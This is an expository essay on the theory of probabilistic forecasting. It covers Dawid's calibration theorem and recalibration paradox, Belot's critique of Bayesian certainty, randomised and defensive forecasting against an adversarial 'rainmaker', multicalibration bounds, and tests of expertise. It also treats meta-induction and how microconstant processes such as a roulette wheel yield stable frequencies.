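Because the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their total is the sum of their variances. A day with forecast p contributes p(1 − p), which is never more than ¼. After n chosen days, the variance of the average error is therefore at most 1/(4n), and by a standard inequality the probability that this average is at least ε in either direction is at most

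1/(4nε²).

With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this is 1%. So a coherent forecaster must be at least 99% sure that after 10,000 days her average forecast will be within 5 points of the frequency of rain.

The full theorem is stronger, since it implies that the gap will eventually stay as small as we like. Dawid proves it by dividing the error on the nth chosen day by n and then adding up the results. However many days are included, the variance of this total is at most ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. A series of fair bets whose total variance stays bounded must converge to a limit, which implies that the ordinary average error goes to zero.

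The proof does not refer to the actual weather. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) distinguishes empirical calibration, which compares forecasts with observed frequencies, from a forecaster's consistency under her own probabilities. Coherence with feedback guarantees only this consistency.

### A forecaster who ignores yesterday's weather

Dawid illustrates the difference with a forecaster who uses Laplace's rule, and so treats the days as independent, each with the same unknown chance of rain. If the frequency of rain settles to some value, her forecasts settle to the same value, and she is then calibrated at the only probability she ends up forecasting. This happens even if the days are not independent.

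Suppose the weather is a Markov chain in which rain follows 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Half of all days are wet in the long run, so her forecasts approach 50% and she looks calibrated. If we test her only on days that follow a wet day, it rains on 80% of them, while her average forecast is about 50%. She had given probability zero to a permanent gap between forecast and frequency on this test set, or on any other chosen in the permitted way.

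Dawid concludes that ordinary calibration is a poor test of a forecaster's model, because the frequency of rain would stabilize unless the weather behaved very strangely. A better test uses days selected by something the model treats as irrelevant.

### The recalibration paradox

Suppose a forecaster finds that it rained on only 20% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. It seems sensible for her to say 20% the next time she is inclined to say 30%. Some earlier writers justified this by treating all the 30% days as exchangeable.

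Dawid showed that she can't coherently do this when she gets feedback. "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts," he wrote, "you are being incoherent." Her 30% for tomorrow already takes account of every past day, including her own poor record. If that record made 20% the right number, her forecast should already have been 20%.

One of his examples concerns the highest temperature in Denver. Each day a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's high is equally likely to be above or below. To her, the outcomes are like tosses of a fair coin. If 80 of the first 100 highs are above the temperatures she named, she has seen something to which she gave a probability of less than one in a billion. She must still give tomorrow's high a 50% chance of being above the temperature she names for it.

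Dawid thought this cast doubt on coherence as an ideal. He accepted a version of the statistician Dennis Lindley's "Cromwell's rule", which says that nobody should give probability zero to something that could realistically happen. A coherent forecaster gives lasting miscalibration probability zero, even though miscalibration is common. Dawid advised people to treat their own probabilities as a hospital treats a diagnostic computer system, using them while the results look good and repairing or replacing them when they don't. He admitted that this policy is incoherent and is not guaranteed to improve calibration.

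In a comment published with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but found it less troubling than Dawid did. To be coherent in the required sense, a person would have to say in advance how she would respond to every piece of information she might ever receive, including scientific theories nobody has thought of yet. No human can do this, but if she had, she would already have decided how to respond to a long run of bad forecasts. No finite run rules out calibration in the limit either, so Kadane asked why she should change anything when the run arrives.

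His reply suggests how a forecaster can coherently learn from her mistakes. Suppose that on certain days her first impression is an 80% chance of rain. From experience, she is 90% sure that it rains on 80% of such days, but she allows a 10% chance that it rains on only 60%. She therefore announces 78% at first (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60%). If it then rains on 60 of 100 such days, that record is about 35,000 times as probable at a 60% rate as at an 80% rate, and she will announce 60% from then on. She uses ordinary conditional probability to correct her impressions before she announces a forecast, so the announced forecasts need no separate correction.

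This works only for mistakes that she thought possible at the start. If she ruled out any rate below 60% and it rains on 40% of such days, she will keep announcing 60% forever, because coherence prevents her from going lower.

Seidenfeld drew a different lesson from the theorem. If every coherent forecaster is certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, the prospect of calibration gives us no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another. This is true before any results come in, but once there is a record, a third person can use it to compare the forecasters, even if each of them must regard her own failures as bad luck.

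### When the confidence turns out to be right

Dawid also described when the forecaster's confidence is justified. Suppose, as an idealisation, that a random process with definite chances produces the weather. If her model includes that process and her starting probabilities don't exclude any part of the model, then under mild conditions her forecasts will approach the true chances, and she will almost certainly be calibrated in fact.

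David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved a very general result of this kind in 1962. Let Q be the true process and P the forecaster's probabilities. Suppose any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, so that she hasn't ruled out anything that could really happen. Then P and Q merge, meaning that, with Q-probability one, the largest difference between them over all future events shrinks to zero as the record grows. The theorem also applies to two people who start with different opinions. If neither has ruled out anything the other thinks possible, each should expect them to come to agree as they see the same evidence.

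The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to give the true process some positive probability, however small. Suppose the forecaster gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The expected sum of the squared differences between her forecasts and the true chances, over all future days, is then at most ½ × ln(1,000), or about 3.5. Over the first 1,000 days, her forecasts will therefore typically be within about 6 percentage points of the true chances. If she had given the true process a probability of only one in a million, the limit on the sum would only double.

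In the Markov example, the forecaster who used Laplace's rule had given the true process zero probability. If she had given it 1%, she would have been more than 99.99% sure of it after 100 days, 80 of which had the same weather as the day before.

Blackwell and Dubins's condition is stricter than calibration requires. If each day is independently wet with a chance of exactly 70%, a forecaster who starts from Laplace's uniform mixture doesn't meet the condition, because she gives that exact value probability zero. However many days she observes, she will still give probability zero to the event "the long-run frequency is exactly 70%", which has probability one under the true process. Her forecasts for the next day still approach 70%, which is enough for calibration.

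Spreading probability widely protects a forecaster when repeated trials have finitely many possible outcomes, as rolls of a die do, but not always when they have infinitely many. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews these results, which the statistician David Freedman proved. In the finite case, a forecaster who gives some probability to every small range of chances is practically guaranteed to approach the true chances. In the infinite case, she can give some probability to every small range around the truth and still become more and more certain of something false. Some starting probabilities succeed whatever the true chances are, but in one mathematical sense most don't.

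Forecasters rarely know that their model includes the truth. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) remarks that Bayesian methods lose much of their appeal when the starting probabilities are wrong, and that people might then prefer methods that protect them in the worst case.

### Belot's case that failure is typical

For any fixed rule that turns past weather into a forecast, some sequence of weather defeats it. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, describes Dawid's 1985 argument that the sequences that defeat every rule a computer could follow must be sparse, since coherent forecasters who use such rules give them probability zero. Belot replies that these sequences are sparse only according to the forecasters' own probabilities. By a measure that doesn't use anyone's probabilities, almost all sequences defeat any given forecaster, and almost all defeat every one of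 those rules at once.

He uses a very weak test, which requires a forecaster to be calibrated separately on the days to which she gives at least a 50% chance and on the days to which she gives less. He takes his measure of size from topology. A set of infinite weather sequences is nowhere dense if any opening run of days can be extended to a longer run that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is the union of a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets. Topologists treat meagre sets as negligibly small, and call a property typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set.

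Belot's proof uses a game in which two players take turns writing down the weather, each adding as many days as they like. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated and the second wants the forecaster to fail. The second player makes each day wet if the forecast is below 50% and dry otherwise, so each forecast is off by at least 50 points. She continues until the average error is at least 25 points on either the days with forecasts below 50% or the remaining days. If the players have already written 1,000 days, this takes at most 3,000 more. Her opponent can then reduce the average error, but she raises it again on every turn, so the average errors never converge to zero. By a theorem about such games, the second player can always win exactly when the set her opponent is aiming for is meagre, so the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set.

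Belot makes the same complaint about learning in general. Suppose someone watches the weather for ever and has to judge whether it will eventually become constant, either wet every day or dry every day. No finite record settles this. If she is open-minded, a long enough run of wet days will persuade her that the weather has become constant, and a suitable mixture of wet and dry days will persuade her that it hasn't. The weather could alternate in this way so that she keeps changing her mind for ever. Belot proves that such sequences are typical, yet she must be certain that she won't meet one. He concludes that the Bayesian account of rationality requires a kind of arrogance. *Pride and Probability* notes that Bayesians had long seen the convergence theorems, which imply this certainty, as a strength of their theory, whereas a number of critics see them as its most serious weakness.

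In 2018 Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues, including Schervish and Seidenfeld, replied in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's topological conditions defeat themselves, because they demand extreme opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. In the game, a player can keep the frequency of rain from ever settling down by writing wet days until 90% of all days so far are wet, then on her next turn writing dry days until 90% are dry, and so on. So by Belot's standard, sequences with a stable frequency are also negligible. Someone who expected whatever is topologically typical would have to be certain that the frequency of heads in tosses of a fair coin never approaches any value. Nobody reasons like this about coins, which suggests that we can infer little about what to expect from what is typical in this sense. Topology is therefore a poor argument against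 the forecaster's certainty, though that doesn't make the certainty reasonable.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, traces the problem to countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinitely many events. The theorems about certain success rely on it. Bayesians who accept only the finite rule can be coherent and still doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) describes later work by Nielsen and Stewart, who also use probabilities that obey only the finite rule and find some that they consider reasonably modest.

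Giving up the infinite rule doesn't help much with finite records. The bound of 1/(4nε²) on the probability of a large average error needs only the finite addition rule, at least for a forecaster who learns nothing each day except whether it rained. She may doubt that she will be calibrated in the limit, but she must still be 99% sure of being within 5 points after 10,000 days. Belot grants that his result is no special problem for practical statisticians, because he regards calibration as remote from practical questions. Statisticians would find it harder to ignore the forecaster in Denver, who has named values that were too low on 80 days out of 100 and still thinks tomorrow's value is as likely to be too high as too low.

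## Calibration without assumptions about the world

The forecaster in Denver couldn't correct her errors and stay coherent. A forecaster who cares more about calibration than coherence can adjust her forecasts whenever they run too high or too low. If she also chooses some forecasts at random, she can guarantee calibration at each level, whatever the weather does.

### Weather that defeats any fixed rule

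A forecaster can't guarantee calibration without randomizing her forecasts. Suppose her rule turns the past weather into a single forecast for tomorrow, and a rainmaker who knows the rule controls the weather. He makes it rain whenever her forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 points.

Dawid proposed this sequence in 1985, in a comment on Oakes's one-page note *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). Oakes's own rainmaker only chooses a chance of rain that differs from the forecast, for example 20% whenever the forecast is 80%. In another comment, Mark Schervish showed that every rule fails on uncountably many sequences.

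A very simple weather pattern can defeat a rule. Laplace's rule starts at 50%, so the first day is dry. The rule then gives 33%, and it rains. The next forecasts are 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%, and the weather is dry, wet, dry, wet. A person would easily notice the pattern, but Laplace's rule misses it because it only counts wet days. In the long run the forecasts average about 50% and it rains on half the days, so they are calibrated over all days. But it rains on every day with a forecast below 50% and on none of the 50% days.

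The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used the same construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's formal logic of induction. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a "universal learning machine". Putnam required that a computer be able to run it and that it eventually learn to predict any sequence a computer program could generate. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that no rule can meet both requirements. If a computer can run the rule, a program can work out each day which weather the rule considers no more than 50% likely and generate exactly that weather, so the rule never learns to predict it.

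Putnam asked for more than calibration, since his machine has to approach certainty about what will happen next. The same sequence defeats both aims.

### Choosing forecasts at random

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998), the forecaster stays calibrated against the rainmaker by drawing her forecasts at random. Several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result couldn't be true, and it was published seven years after the first version. *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) states the theorem using the calibration term of the Brier score. There is a randomised forecasting rule such that, for every ε above zero and every sequence of weather, this term is below ε with probability greater than 1 − ε once enough days have passed.

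The rainmaker may know her method, including the odds she uses, and all past forecasts and weather. He sees everything except her randomisation, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) put it in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, so he has to fix today's weather before he sees today's forecast. Belot notes that randomising wouldn't help her if he could react to the number she announces. So a rain forecaster can rely on the theorem, but the traffic forecaster from the last section can't.

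Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, works through a small case in which the forecaster may say only 25% or 75%. With so few levels, she counts as calibrated if it rains on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. She keeps two tallies:

- The excess, e, is the number of wet 25% days minus half the number of 25% days.
- The deficit, d, is half the number of 75% days minus the number of wet 75% days.

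If d is zero or negative, she can safely say 75%, and if e is zero or negative, she can safely say 25%. If both are positive, she says 25% with probability d/(d + e) and 75% otherwise.

Suppose e is 6 and d is 3, so that e² + d² is 45. She says 25% with probability 1/3. If it rains, there is a 1/3 chance that e rises to 6.5 and a 2/3 chance that d falls to 2.5, and the average of e² + d² is 45.25. If it stays dry, e falls to 5.5 or d rises to 3.5 with the same probabilities, and the average is again 45.25, so the rainmaker's choice doesn't affect it.

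If we count a negative tally as zero, e² + d² never grows by more than a quarter a day on average. After 10,000 days its average is at most 2,500, so each tally is typically about 50 days or less. Like the guarantee for the adaptive prediction ranges described earlier, this one covers the whole run of days, not any particular day.

### Hart's proof

Sergiu Hart found a short proof of the theorem in 1995 and wrote it out in full in *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022). On each of T days, the forecaster chooses one of N evenly spaced forecasts. Her score is the average distance between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days she gave it.

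1. Suppose she knew the rainmaker's strategy, including any odds he uses. Each day she could calculate the chance of rain and announce the nearest permitted forecast, which is at most 1/(2N) away.
2. Luck would still cause errors. Over n days at one level, the number of wet days typically differs from the sum of the chances by at most ½√n. The total over all levels is greatest when she uses them equally often, and it is then ½√(NT), or ½√(N/T) per day.
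3. If T is at least N³, the error from luck is at most 1/(2N). Adding the rounding error gives an expected score of at most 1/N.
4. She therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could adopt. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, she must then have a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them, so she doesn't need to know his.

The fourth step replaces a separate reply to each strategy with a single reply to all of them. This is usually a mistake, but Hart explains that it is valid here because each player has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random.

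With ten levels, 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of at most 10 percentage points. Reducing this bound to 1 point takes a million days, or about 2,700 years of daily forecasts. The proof also shows that a strategy exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Even for ten days and eleven permitted forecasts, the number of fixed rules the forecaster could mix has more than 1,000 digits. Pomatto's method shows that practical strategies exist too.

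### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a method that needs no randomness. They imagine a sceptic who bets against the forecaster at her own odds. He starts with $1 and may not risk going into debt. If she forecasts rain with probability p, he can buy or sell tickets for p dollars each that pay $1 if it rains. Buying S tickets gains him S × (y − p), where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If her forecasts were the true chances, he would have at most a 1% chance of ever turning his dollar into $100, so his getting rich would be strong evidence against them.

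Each day, before the forecaster names a price, the sceptic must announce how many tickets he would buy at each possible price. This number, S(p), must change with the price without jumps. She looks for a price at which he would buy none. If he would buy at every price, she says 100%, and he can't profit from tickets that cost $1. If he would sell at every price, she says 0%, and he gets nothing for them. Otherwise, S(p) must be zero at some price because it has no jumps, and she names that price. His money therefore never grows.

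To be calibrated, she plays against a sceptic whose strategy would make money from miscalibration. In a simplified version,

S(p) = Σ K(p, pᵢ) × (yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over past days and K gives more weight to days with forecasts close to p. Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts near 30% and too rarely after forecasts near 70%. S is then positive near 30% and negative near 70%, so she picks a number in between where the past errors cancel. This is the kind of method that Perdomo and Recht defend.

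Vovk and colleagues tried this on 1,000 random outcomes followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. They rose again when the ones began, with a pause near 50%. Laplace's rule reacts much more slowly and would still give about 25% after the 1,000 zeros.

Against Dawid's rainmaker, the defensive forecasts approach 50%, some from just below and some from just above. It rains after every forecast below 50% and after none above it, but a sceptic whose bets change smoothly with the forecast must bet almost the same way at 49.99% as at 50.01%. Vovk and colleagues point out that nobody who reads the forecasts with limited precision could notice the failure of calibration either. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* proves that deterministic forecasts can guarantee a continuous form of calibration. The forecaster therefore needs randomness only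 if we judge calibration using sharp boundaries between forecast levels.

### How fast the errors can shrink

Researchers measure these guarantees by the total calibration error. This is the absolute difference between the sum of the forecasts and the number of events at each forecast level, added up over all levels. Hart's argument gives a total of order T^(2/3) over T days. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 over a million days, or an average of 1 percentage point per day.

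For more than two decades nobody could improve the exponent. In 2025 Dagan and colleagues proved that something slightly below 2/3 is possible, though they didn't calculate how much, and that no method can guarantee an exponent below 0.54389. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit figure, about 0.6629, which lowers the 10,000 for a million days to roughly 9,500. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives a version that runs in on the order of T^3.5 steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. For a million days that is still more than 10²¹ steps, so these improvements matter for theory but hardly at all for forecasters.

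When calibration is measured in a way that treats nearby forecasts almost alike, existing methods keep the error over T days to order √T. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that the rainmaker can always force an error of that order, so no method can guarantee a better rate. One existing method uses no randomness, and the total distance between its forecasts and some perfectly calibrated sequence is never more than 2√T + 1. After 10,000 days the total is at most 201, or an average of about 2 percentage points a day.

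### Calibration on many groups at once

A listener may need forecasts that are calibrated on windy days, on Mondays and in coastal towns, and these groups overlap. Multicalibration means calibration at each forecast level within every group on a list. Known methods guarantee it against any rainmaker, with a total error over T forecasts of order T^(2/3) × √(log G) for G groups, ignoring further logarithmic factors. Going from 1,000 groups to a million multiplies this bound by only about 1.4.

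*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the exponent of 2/3 can't be improved, even for three groups that don't overlap. In the proof, the forecaster is told the true chance of rain every day. The groups are the days on which her forecast is well above that chance, well below it, and close to it. If she only had to be calibrated overall, she could move her forecasts away from the true chance to offset earlier bad luck. Checking calibration within each group reveals this, and forecasting the true chance leaves her with an error of order T^(2/3) from luck alone.

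If there are only a few groups and they don't depend on the forecast, the forecaster can get the better rate for ordinary calibration by running a separate method for each combination of groups (eight combinations for three groups).

| Required calibration | Best exponent known | Exponent nobody can beat |
|---|---|---|
| At each level, on all days | 0.6629 | 0.5439 |
| With nearby forecasts treated almost alike | 0.5 | 0.5 |
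| At each level, on many groups or on groups that depend on the forecast | 0.6667 | 0.6667 |

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) compares forecasting against a rainmaker who tries to defeat the forecaster with learning from random samples. Random sampling makes ordinary calibration easier. For multicalibration, which requires calibration on many groups, the exponents are the same in both settings, so a forecaster gains little speed by assuming that the cases are a random sample.

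### What someone who knows nothing can achieve

None of these methods requires measurements such as barometer readings. Suppose the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet forever, and a forecaster always says 50%. Foster and Vohra point out in their 2011 survey that she is calibrated on all days, on odd days and on even days. She fails only on a check that depends on the pattern. For example, every day that follows two dry days is wet, but she still gives a 50% chance of rain.

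Adding that check would force her to learn something about the weather. The survey describes a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that, for any list of checks based on past outcomes, even an infinite one, some randomised method passes them all in the long run. The list could contain every check a computer could run. A forecaster who passed all of those would eventually predict any computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument no computer could carry out her method. In practice someone has to choose a shorter list, and choosing which groups to put on it takes some knowledge of the weather. Without that knowledge, the forecasts may be little sharper than base rates.

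Foster and Hart conclude that we should judge expertise by the whole Brier score, because anyone can make its calibration term small. They also show how to make an expert's forecasts calibrated without losing her skill at sorting the days, which they call "calibeating". Each day, a second forecaster looks at the expert's forecast and announces how often it has rained on past days when she gave the same forecast. If it rains on 80% of the days when she says 90% and on 20% of the days when she says 10%, these announcements approach 80% and 20%. In the long run, the second forecaster's Brier score is at least as good as the expert's score without its calibration term, whatever the weather. The second forecaster needs no knowledge of the weather beyond the record of past rain, but relies on the expert's sorting of the days to produce sharp forecasts.

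Guaranteed calibration is still useful to listeners. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that it eliminates swap regret in the long run for every listener whose possible gains and losses are bounded.

### Telling experts from impostors

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that an impostor can pass many other tests too. Suppose a test gives a verdict after a finite number of days and, whatever the true chances are, has at least a 95% probability of passing anyone who announces them. An impostor who knows the test then has a randomised strategy that passes with practically the same probability in any weather. The proof follows Hart's. If the impostor knew the rainmaker's strategy, she could announce the true chances and pass, so by a version of the minimax theorem she has one strategy that works whatever the rainmaker does.

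In Pomatto's example, a forecaster announces a probability for every possible sequence of wet and dry days over n days. She passes if she gave the actual sequence a higher probability than a public benchmark did. An impostor can pick one sequence at random, give it zero probability, and raise the benchmark's probabilities for all the others in proportion. She fails only if the sequence she picked occurs. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences, so her chance of failing is about 0.1%.

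Tests can do better if the tester never has to declare a pass. In another of Pomatto's examples, restated here with wet and dry days instead of white and black swans, the forecaster announces probabilities for the whole endless future. The tester uses these probabilities to find a number n such that there is less than a 5% chance that the first n days will all be wet and a later day will be dry. He fails her only if that happens, so someone who announces the true probabilities is at least 95% sure to pass. But an impostor who picks at random from a finite list of announcements will fail whichever one she picks if a long enough wet spell is followed by a dry day.

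This example shows that such tests are possible, but it would rarely fail anyone, because it can do so only if the weather begins with a long wet spell. It also relies on the infinite version of the addition rule, which ensures that a suitable n exists. Because of that rule, anyone who gives endless rain a positive probability must become nearly certain of it after enough wet days. Pomatto calls this a form of faith in induction.

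Other tests work because they limit what the impostor can do. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed one in which the outcomes can encode a large number followed by its factors, and a forecaster fails if she doesn't give the correct factors a high probability when they appear. To be sure of passing, an impostor would have to factor large numbers quickly, which most computer scientists think is infeasible. Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues allow only weather processes that a forecaster could learn about from data, and require her to name a date by which she will have learned enough to make sharp forecasts.

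The most practical option is to compare several forecasters. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. On the days when the 80/20 forecaster says 80% and her colleague says 50%, it rains 80% of the time, so she passes and he fails. If one of the forecasters knows the true chances, a forecaster who doesn't know them can't be sure of passing this test. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none of the forecasters knows the true chances, they may all be able to pass a comparative test without knowing anything.

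### Weighting methods by their past success

A person who knows nothing about the weather can also rely on whichever forecasters have done well. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz calls this meta-induction, because it applies induction to prediction methods instead of to events. Copying the current leader can go wrong, since a rainmaker could make each new leader's forecasts wrong. Schurz therefore recommends averaging the forecasts and giving more weight to methods with better records.

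Sterkenburg describes a simple version in which a forecaster starts by giving each of N methods a weight of 1/N. After each day, the forecaster multiplies each method's weight by the probability it gave to the weather that occurred, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The calculation is the same as updating by conditional probability, but the forecaster doesn't have to believe that any of the methods is correct.

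The score is the logarithmic penalty, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. An 80% forecast of rain costs 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't. Over many days, a method's penalties add up to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence of weather. The mixture's probability for that sequence is the average of the N methods' probabilities, so it is at least 1/N of the best one. Therefore, in any weather,

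mixture's total penalty ≤ best method's total penalty + ln N.

With 1,000 methods, ln N is about 6.9, or less than 0.007 a day over 1,000 days. Similar theorems cover other scores. If daily penalties lie between 0 and 1, and the penalty for an average of forecasts is never more than the average of their penalties, a suitable weighting keeps the average excess below √(ln N / (2T)). For 1,000 methods and 1,000 days, that is about 0.06.

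Schurz uses such theorems to answer Hume in two steps. First, the theorems justify meta-induction without assuming that the future will resemble the past, since they hold in every possible world. If a fortune teller forecast best, meta-induction would shift weight to her forecasts. Second, scientific methods have forecast better than fortune tellers so far, so by meta-induction we should rely on science. The argument isn't circular, because the justification for relying on past success comes from the theorems.

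In a 2020 article, Sterkenburg found that this comes close to justifying induction but objected that it supports relying on induction only for now. We use meta-induction to choose the next forecast, and after tomorrow's result it might lead us to a different method. Schurz holds that our trust in any particular method should be provisional in this way, and that only meta-induction has a justification that doesn't depend on the track record. That is enough for someone who makes one forecast a day, but an engineer who has to decide now how large a reservoir will be needed over the next fifty years must trust a method for longer.

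Even the next forecast depends on the choice of methods and starting weights. Suppose the pool contains only the 80/20 forecaster's method and the one that reverses on 1 January, with equal starting weights. Their records are identical until then, so their weights stay equal. On 1 January one method gives 80%, the other gives 20%, and the mixture gives 50%, although all our experience of the weather favours 80%. If the weather goes on as before, the mixture soon recovers. Whatever the weather does, the mixture's total penalty is never more than ln 2, or 0.69, above that of the better method. But that guarantee gives no reason to prefer 80% on the first day.

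People keep inventing new methods, so Schurz extended the theorem to pools that grow over time, as long as the number of methods, N, grows more slowly than exponentially. This condition ensures that the ratio in the bound, ln N divided by the number of days, still shrinks to zero.

A mixture can do nearly as well as the best method in its pool without being accurate or calibrated. If the pool contains only one method, the mixture repeats all of that method's errors. A larger pool can also fail, for example if a rainmaker always chooses the weather that the mixture considers no more than 50% likely. The mixture's penalty is then at least ln 2 every day, so it does no better than someone who always says 50%. By the theorem, no method in the pool can have a total penalty more than ln N below the mixture's, so over a long run none can have an average daily penalty much below ln 2. Some method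 outside the pool may predict this weather perfectly, but if we add it, the rainmaker can choose new weather in the same way against the new mixture. A mixture of every method that a computer could run would eventually predict any weather that a program could generate, but by Putnam's argument no computer can run that mixture.

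## Features of the world that make simplified descriptions predictive

A forecaster who assumes nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration but not sharpness. Meteorologists achieve both, even though their measurements omit nearly everything about the atmosphere. Explaining their success requires facts about the world. Some processes produce nearly the same frequencies whatever the omitted details are, and in others the effects of those details cancel out.

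### A wheel with narrow sectors

A player spins a wheel with many equal sectors, alternately red and black, and a fixed pointer shows where it stops. The colour depends on how hard she spins, which nobody measures, yet red comes up about half the time for strong and weak players alike.

The French mathematician Poincaré explained why in *Science and Hypothesis*, using what philosophers call the method of arbitrary functions. According to *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013), the philosopher Johannes von Kries had the basic idea earlier but gave no precise proof.

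Let θ be the total angle the wheel turns, including full turns, and let φ(θ) be the density of a player's spins, so that a share φ(θ)dθ of them end between θ and θ + dθ. We don't know φ, but we assume it is continuous. Let each sector have width ε, and let M and m be the highest and lowest values of φ across a red sector and the black one next to it.

- The red sector's share of the spins is at most Mε.
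- The black sector's share is at least mε.
- Red's share can therefore exceed black's by at most (M − m)ε. By the same reasoning, black's can't exceed red's by more than that.

If the sectors are narrow enough that φ barely changes from one to the next, M and m are almost equal, and so are the two shares. This holds for every pair of neighbouring sectors, so red's total share is close to half.

We can work out how close red's share is to one half if φ rises to a single peak of height H and then falls. The differences M − m add up to at most 2H over all the pairs, because φ climbs by H and drops by H. The red and black totals therefore differ by at most 2Hε, and red's share is within Hε of one half. Suppose the sectors are 10° wide, and a player's spins range from five to nine full turns in a triangular pattern that peaks at seven. Then H is 1/720 per degree, and red comes up between 48.6%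 and 51.4% of the time. The same limits apply to a stronger player whose spins follow the same pattern but range from eight to twelve turns.

Poincaré used similar reasoning for the minor planets. They orbit at slightly different speeds, so after many orbits they are spread almost evenly around the sky, nearly regardless of where they started. He found an exception: if the planets start along a certain tightly wound spiral, they all reach the same longitude on a particular date. He could not prove that they had not started this way, but he saw no reason why whatever formed them would have followed such a complicated curve.

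### Strevens's generalisation and where it fails

Strevens describes the general pattern in *Probability Out Of Determinism*. A process is microconstant for an outcome if, within any small range of starting conditions, the same proportion leads to that outcome. He calls this proportion the strike ratio. It is one half for red on our wheel, and would be one third if a third of the sectors were red. If the starting conditions are distributed smoothly enough to be nearly even within each small range, the outcome's frequency will be close to the strike ratio.

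This is how a forecast can leave out nearly every detail and still be sharp. If a casino has two wheels, one four-fifths red and the other one-fifth red, a forecaster who knows only which wheel is in use can give red an 80% or a 20% chance, and will be calibrated at each level for any player whose spin speeds vary smoothly. The weather may be partly similar, with low pressure corresponding to the redder wheel and the many unmeasured details to the speed of the spin. The analogy doesn't prove that the atmosphere is microconstant for rain.

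To be calibrated over 100 spins, the forecaster also needs the colours to be roughly independent. Strevens shows that they can be even when the speeds aren't. Suppose a player gets tired, and each spin tends to be a little weaker than the one before. If the joint probability distribution of successive speeds is smooth, knowing the colour of one spin still doesn't help predict the next.

The explanation fails if the wheel wobbles in a way that favours red at some speeds and black at others, because the frequency of red then depends on the player. It also fails if the speeds vary too little, since a machine that repeated its spins to within a degree or two could produce red every time. Thorp and Shannon's roulette device exploited a similar weakness by measuring the ball's motion to narrow the range of places where it might stop.

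It is hard to say exactly how smooth the speeds must be. In *Microequiprobability*, Schwarz takes a realistic-looking curve of speeds and copies one short section of it over and over. The new curve is about as even from one sector to the next as the original, but red now comes up more than 55% of the time, because the small imbalances between neighbouring sectors, which cancel in the original, keep favouring red. A comment under the article proposes a limit based on the curve's total rise and fall. For a curve with a single peak, this is the 2Hε calculated above.

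One could avoid the difficulty by imagining ever narrower sectors. *Less is Different* (2011) describes how the probability of red then tends to one half, however the wheel spins and slows. Strevens makes a similar point about ever faster spins, but objects that people can spin a real wheel only so fast, so its behaviour at infinite speed can't explain what happens in a casino.

*Reviving Frequentism* (2021) identifies another problem. If φ is itself a probability distribution, the method explains one probability by another. Strevens therefore uses the frequencies of actual speeds. He adds that these frequencies must be smooth for a lasting reason, which for coin tosses and spins is human physiology. A new player at the wheel will have her own range of speeds, but their frequencies will almost certainly be smooth too. In contrast, he imagines a country where 20 of 200 presidents were called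 James. Nothing about the country keeps that frequency at 10%, so we shouldn't expect it to continue.

### Causes that average out

An insurer can't tell which of its customers will die next year. But if each of 10,000 customers has a 1% chance of dying, and the deaths are independent, the total will typically be within about 10 of 100. Thousands of separate causes push the number up or down, and their effects mostly cancel.

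Some dependence does little harm to the prediction. If the customers lived in households of four whose members always died together, the typical difference from 100 would only double, to about 20. Causes that affect everyone, such as epidemics, can do far more harm. If they gave the deaths of any two customers a correlation of just 0.01, the typical difference would be about 100. Taking on more customers would shrink the household effect as a percentage of deaths, but not the effect of epidemics.

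Averaging can also happen within a single event. Poincaré explains that an error follows the bell curve if it is the sum of very many small, independent errors, each as likely to be positive as negative. If temperature forecasts err in this way, with a standard deviation of 2°C, a forecaster who expects a high of 18°C can give a 16% chance of a high above 20°C without knowing any of the small influences.

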